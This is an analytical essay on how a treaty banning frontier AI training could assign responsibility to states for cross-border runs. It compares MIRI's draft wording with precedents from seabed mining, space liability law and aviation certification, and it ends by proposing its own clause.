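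But Article V requires each Party to ensure that every cluster above 16 H100s "within their jurisdiction" is in a declared facility that inspectors can reach. Britain could not ensure that for a cluster in Riyadh. Article I also mentions development "by and within non-Party states and jurisdictions", where "jurisdictions" plainly means places. Interpreters normally assume that a term has the same meaning throughout a treaty, which favors the narrower reading.

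The broader reading is probably better, given the agreement's purpose. But a government that did not want to restrain its own company would have a reasonable argument for doing nothing, and the company could finish several training runs before anyone resolved the dispute.

### What the newer draft changed

The two MIRI texts differ more on who runs the agreement than on whom it covers. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues start with a council of two, the United States and China, which decides by consensus.

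A change in how training runs are approved would matter a great deal to companies that train abroad. In the earlier version, a reported run is approved if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, so a British company might lawfully do a 10²³ FLOP run in Saudi Arabia without anyone visiting the site. In the newer version, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing while at the training facility. Saudi Arabia, as a non-Party, would have no duty to let them in. If it refused, then on the broader reading of "jurisdiction" Britain would have to stop even this medium-sized run, and companies from member states could do serious training only in countries that admitted the inspectors.

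Both versions also require a Party that discovers a run above the limit to report and halt it, and neither restricts this duty to runs within the Party's jurisdiction. Read literally, the duty would require Britain to halt a Saudi government run that British spies had found, but Britain could not lawfully send officials to Saudi Arabia to do so. A sensible reading limits the duty to runs that a state has lawful power to stop. That would include the British company's run, but only once Britain had discovered it.

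MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, does not change the central phrase. It says Parties need not enforce the ban on non-signatories but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Companies do not sign treaties, so this leaves open whether a Party must enforce the ban on its own company when that company trains in a non-signatory's territory.

### A ban on help that covers research

The newer draft's separate article on research, Article VIII, comes closer to dealing with work that crosses borders. It bars Parties from assisting or encouraging banned research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it. Scher and colleagues explain that they listed these activities so that each state would be responsible for its part of a divided project. Their example is a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Google DeepMind's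 London office could fit that description well.

However, "research" in this article means work such as better training methods, more efficient chips and techniques for training across scattered sites. A developer could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP using well-known methods. That run would break the limit on training, but it might not count as banned research, in which case the express prohibition on funding and hosting would not apply to it.

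Article I partly closes this gap. A Party may not "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and under the draft any unauthorized development above the limits is presumed to have that aim. A government that paid for a forbidden run abroad would surely be engaging in it. It is less clear that a government permits such a run by failing to stop a private bank from lending the money.

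The ban on help is also addressed to governments. MIRI interprets it more broadly in a post called *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025), describing duties that "travel with people and organizations" and make it unlawful for "Parties and their persons" to enable banned research anywhere. It also says that researchers who move to a non-Party to escape the rules should risk arrest. Neither "their persons" nor "anywhere" appears in the article. A court would probably give a drafter's blog post little weight unless the negotiating states had adopted the same explanation. The drafters could easily add both terms to the treaty and apply them to training as well as research.

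### Earlier campaign drafts

In 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian group, ran a competition for students to draft a treaty halting large-scale AI development. Its brief called for governments to shut down large clusters and make it a crime to develop artificial general intelligence. A draft on Scribd that closely matches the brief, and was probably an entry, uses the phrase "within its territory or under its control elsewhere".

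This is nearly the formula in the IAEA's safeguards agreements, but it omits "under its jurisdiction". The omission removes an ambiguity, but also the best argument for covering private companies abroad. A British start-up in a rented Saudi data hall is not on British territory, and the British government does not control it the way it might control a military base.

Some other campaign drafts have each state promise to prohibit development above a computing limit, without mentioning territory, jurisdiction or nationality. Such a promise may be narrower than its universal wording suggests. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally applies to a state's entire territory, and the convention leaves open whether such a promise extends any further.

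The competition brief also called for a ban on training models with more than 500 million parameters (another name for weights). That is far below the 1.5 billion in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But a limit on size would make split runs much easier to handle than a limit on FLOP. If four countries each host a full copy of a model that exceeds the size limit, each is hosting the training of a forbidden model, however small its share of the arithmetic. An agreement could use a much higher size limit to trigger reporting, then use FLOP to decide whether the run is lawful.

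### Certifying states instead of companies

Robert Trager and 11 coauthors proposed a different kind of agreement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organization would certify states, rather than individual developers, if their AI regulation met common standards. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs.

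Aviation already works partly this way. The American regulator rates other countries' aviation authorities as well as checking particular airlines. When it downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. The restriction applied to all Mexican airlines, however careful they were, which gave the whole industry a reason to press the government to improve.

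A trade ban would avoid the argument about the nationality of the British company with a Saudi cluster. If Saudi Arabia had no certificate, the company could not sell a model trained there in any certified market, whatever its nationality and even if it reincorporated elsewhere. MIRI likewise suggests banning imports of AI services developed in non-Parties.

Model weights carry no mark showing where they were trained, unlike an airliner, whose tail shows its country of registration. Certified states would need training records from the developer, and a dishonest developer could claim that a Saudi model came from London. A bigger difficulty would arise if the United States had no certificate, because Britain would then have to refuse Gemini and ChatGPT, which would hurt Britain far more than refusing a Saudi product.

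The certifying organization would also have to decide what a state must regulate. If its standards covered only training within a state's territory, Britain could hold a certificate while British companies trained models abroad. The trade ban would punish those companies when they tried to sell their models, but Britain would still have met the standards.

### Two sponsors for a seabed miner

Under the treaty rules for deep-seabed mining, a company that has one state's nationality but is controlled from another needs both states to sponsor it, which makes both responsible for it. The 2011 advisory opinion on sponsors' duties added that when several sponsoring states are liable for damage, each is normally liable for all of it. A similar rule for AI would make both Britain and the United States answerable for DeepMind Technologies, which is incorporated in Britain and has an American owner.

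In practice, there has often been no second sponsor. The Metals Company, a mining firm incorporated in Canada, held exploration rights in the Pacific through one subsidiary sponsored by Nauru and another by Tonga. Canada sponsored neither. The International Seabed Authority, which administers the mining rules, has generally accepted a small state's legal authority over a locally incorporated company as effective control, without looking closely at who owns the company. The 2011 opinion warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", and an AI agreement would risk the same problem unless it defined control by ownership and actual management.

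The company then bypassed the system. In April 2025, before the Authority had finished its rules for commercial mining, the company's American subsidiary applied to the US government for a mining permit instead. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and a 1980 US statute lets the government license American citizens, including companies organized under American law, to mine beyond national waters. The head of the Authority objected that no state could authorize such mining on its own.

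A lab could easily copy this move. If Britain refused to let DeepMind Technologies take part in a frontier run, Google could assign the work to an American subsidiary and ask Washington for permission. Dual sponsorship restrains a company only while both sponsors belong to the agreement, or while the company needs something members control.

Members of the convention still control some of what The Metals Company needs. Its parent was Canadian. Its partner Allseas, which supplied the ship for collecting minerals, is based in Switzerland, and the ship flies Malta's flag. All three states belong to the convention, which forbids members to recognize mineral rights acquired outside its rules. How far they must also restrain the companies involved is open to argument, because the convention doesn't plainly ban helping an unsponsored miner. An AI agreement should plainly ban comparable help.

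### Several states for one rocket

Space law assigns responsibility to more states at once. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, which need authorization and continuing supervision. This is much stricter than the general rules on attribution, under which a state usually isn't responsible for a company's conduct. But the treaty does not define "national activities", so lawyers argue about what the term covers, as they might with "jurisdiction" in MIRI's drafts.

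The 1972 Liability Convention is more precise about who pays for damage. A "launching State" is one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. When a launch has several launching States, they are jointly liable, so a victim's government can claim the full amount from any one of them. The launching States can then divide the cost among themselves, by prior agreement if they have one. For damage on the ground, the claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

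Rocket Lab, an American company, launches from the Mahia Peninsula in New Zealand. Both governments license its flights, New Zealand because they launch from its territory and the United States because the company is American. If a Japanese company buys the launch, Japan may also be a launching state, though lawyers disagree about whether a private purchase counts as procurement by the government. Rocket Lab's position resembles OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi and is good evidence that a host state and a home state can regulate the same activity without either giving up its authority.

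Compensation is a poor model for a training ban, though. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A forbidden training run may cause no damage that anyone can price, or, if critics are right, it may kill everyone who could claim compensation. The useful part of the Liability Convention is its list of the states connected to a launch. Training runs near 10²⁴ FLOP are also more common and easier to hide than space launches were when states accepted the convention's strict rules.

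### Five wordings

To compare these models, suppose Britain and the UAE have joined an agreement and the United States and Saudi Arabia have not. Each wording in the table below includes the duties in the rows above it.

| Wording | What each Party must prohibit and prevent |
|---|---|
| Territory | Frontier training on its territory |
| Control | Frontier training at other places under its control |
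| Citizens | Frontier training by its citizens anywhere |
| Companies | Frontier training anywhere by companies incorporated or controlled at home, and funding for it |
| Joint | The same conduct, with the host state and the developer's home state each answerable for the whole run |

The next table lists who must act. In the split run, a British company divides 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP equally among Britain, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The entries assume that the limit applies to the run's total compute, wherever its parts take place.

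| Case | Territory | Control | Citizens | Companies | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London staff direct chips in America | Nobody, unless directing counts as training | Nobody, with the same exception | Britain, for British staff | Britain, for British staff and DeepMind Technologies | As under Companies |
| OpenAI trains on G42's cluster in Abu Dhabi | UAE | UAE | UAE | UAE | UAE |
| British company rents chips in Saudi Arabia | Nobody | Nobody | Britain, for British staff | Britain | Britain |
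| British engineer works for OpenAI in California | Nobody | Nobody | Britain | Britain | Britain |
| British company splits a run among four states | Britain and UAE, for their shares | Britain and UAE, for their shares | The same, plus Britain for British staff on the rest | Britain for the whole run, UAE for its share | Britain and UAE, each for the whole run |

A state that the agreement requires to act breaches it immediately if its own government carries out or orders the run. If a private developer carries out the run, the state is in breach only if it failed to outlaw the run or take reasonable steps to stop it. The United States and Saudi Arabia cannot breach an agreement they have not joined, so "nobody" in the table means that the run can proceed without any state breaching the agreement.

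### London and Abu Dhabi

DeepMind's London office is the hardest of the five cases. Under the citizens wording, Britain would have to stop a British engineer in London from directing a run in Iowa but could ignore a French engineer doing the same work in the same office. The companies wording would also cover DeepMind Technologies, but other Alphabet companies employ its workforce, so Google could take the British company out of the project and let the foreign staff continue in the same building.

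Joint responsibility does not help, because the chips and the developer are both American. The agreement lacks a rule about conduct in Britain. If it required each Party to stop anyone on its territory from designing, launching or directing a frontier run elsewhere, nationality and employment contracts would no longer matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention gets a similar result by combining its territorial duty with its ban on assistance.

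The Abu Dhabi case is the easiest because every wording requires the UAE to act. The Emirati government would breach the agreement if it licensed the training run or never checked what OpenAI was doing. It could not use American control of the model as a defense, because the duty covers training on its territory, regardless of who possesses the resulting model.

The companies wording would also cover Emirati money in other countries, so the drafters would need to define funding carefully. Paying for a particular run is clearly funding it. Buying shares in a developer also helps to pay for its runs, but if every shareholding counted, any British pension fund with Alphabet shares might put Britain in breach. The rule should cover money knowingly provided for a forbidden run, and investments large enough to give the investor a say in whether the run takes place.

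### Companies and citizens abroad

Only the companies and joint wordings fully cover the British company in Saudi Arabia. Under the citizens wording, Britain must act against the company's British employees, but the company could continue with an all-foreign technical staff. The phrase "controlled at home" covers a Saudi subsidiary that takes orders from London. If the company has moved its incorporation, ownership, management and funding to non-Parties and employs no citizens of a Party, no wording in the table makes any state responsible. MIRI's drafts would have the same effect as the companies wording if "jurisdiction" includes nationality, and as the territory wording if it does not.

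The case of the British engineer in California shows that a broader wording can be worse. Three of the five wordings would put Britain in breach for failing to outlaw an ordinary job abroad. If the rule covered only citizens who were trying to evade the agreement, usually nobody would be responsible for the engineer. That gap is tolerable because OpenAI's training run is an American project whether or not one of its employees is British.

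### The split run

If the agreement counts the whole training run, Britain and the UAE must act, but under the wording based on territory they can stop only the shares within their own borders. The remaining shares, in Saudi Arabia and the United States, total 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still 50% above the limit, and neither country has promised to stop them. The wording based on companies works better because Britain must order its company to stop the run everywhere.

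The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is useful for detecting runs split between countries because it treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", even when they are in different buildings. Ten H100s in Britain and ten in the UAE would exceed the threshold of 16 if a developer linked them for one job, and both governments would have to make sure the chips were in declared facilities.

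Under the joint wording, the UAE would also be responsible for the Saudi and American shares of the run. That seems unfair if the developer concealed them. A host could reasonably be responsible for the whole run once it knew, or should have known, that the total exceeded the limit. But because it cannot switch off machines in another country, its duty should then be to stop its own share and warn the other members.

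### What joint responsibility adds

The joint wording makes little difference in most of the table because usually only one of the two states has joined. It matters more when both have. If a British company rents a cluster in Abu Dhabi, for example, the companies wording already gives both governments a duty. But each may do very little, Britain because it assumes Emirati inspectors are watching the building, and the UAE because it assumes British regulators are watching the company.

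An agreement could give each state a task that suits its powers and let neither use the other's failure as an excuse. The UAE would check the chips, the electricity and the operator's logs, and Britain would check the company's contracts, code and staff. They would also have to share their findings, since an invoice in London might be the first sign that a log in Abu Dhabi is false. This would be more realistic than holding each state fully responsible if the run goes ahead, as the Liability Convention does for damage, because governments would be reluctant to accept that for a breach they could not have prevented.

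The operator could do much of this work. Richardson and colleagues discuss earlier proposals for operators to keep records, verify developers' commitments and enforce rules. The planned operators at Stargate UAE are American, so the UAE should require access to their records as a condition of operating there, rather than rely on the US government for help.

### A wording that covers the gaps

A clause built from the useful parts of these models would require each Party to prohibit and prevent:

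- any part of a frontier training run that uses chips on its territory or at a place under its control, whoever owns or operates them;
- the design, launch, direction or knowing funding of a frontier run by anyone on its territory, wherever the chips are;
- frontier training anywhere by companies incorporated at home or controlled from there, including through subsidiaries;
- the organization or direction of a frontier run abroad by its citizens, if they mean to evade the agreement.

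A further sentence should require each Party to perform its own duties in full when several Parties have duties over the same run. The clause would also need to define "control", and to define "frontier run" so that it counts all the computing for one model regardless of location.

Under this clause, Britain must stop DeepMind's London staff from directing a frontier run in America and must stop the British company in Saudi Arabia. The UAE must stop OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. In the split run, Britain must stop the developer everywhere, and the UAE must shut down its share of the run. Britain has no duty to pursue the engineer in California unless they are leading an attempt to get around the ban.

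The clause would require Britain to close down a large part of DeepMind's work, even though the chips were in a country free to continue. A government unwilling to do that could leave out the second item and keep the rest. It should then admit that it had given up frontier training on British chips and by British companies, but that people in London could still design frontier models for a foreign developer.
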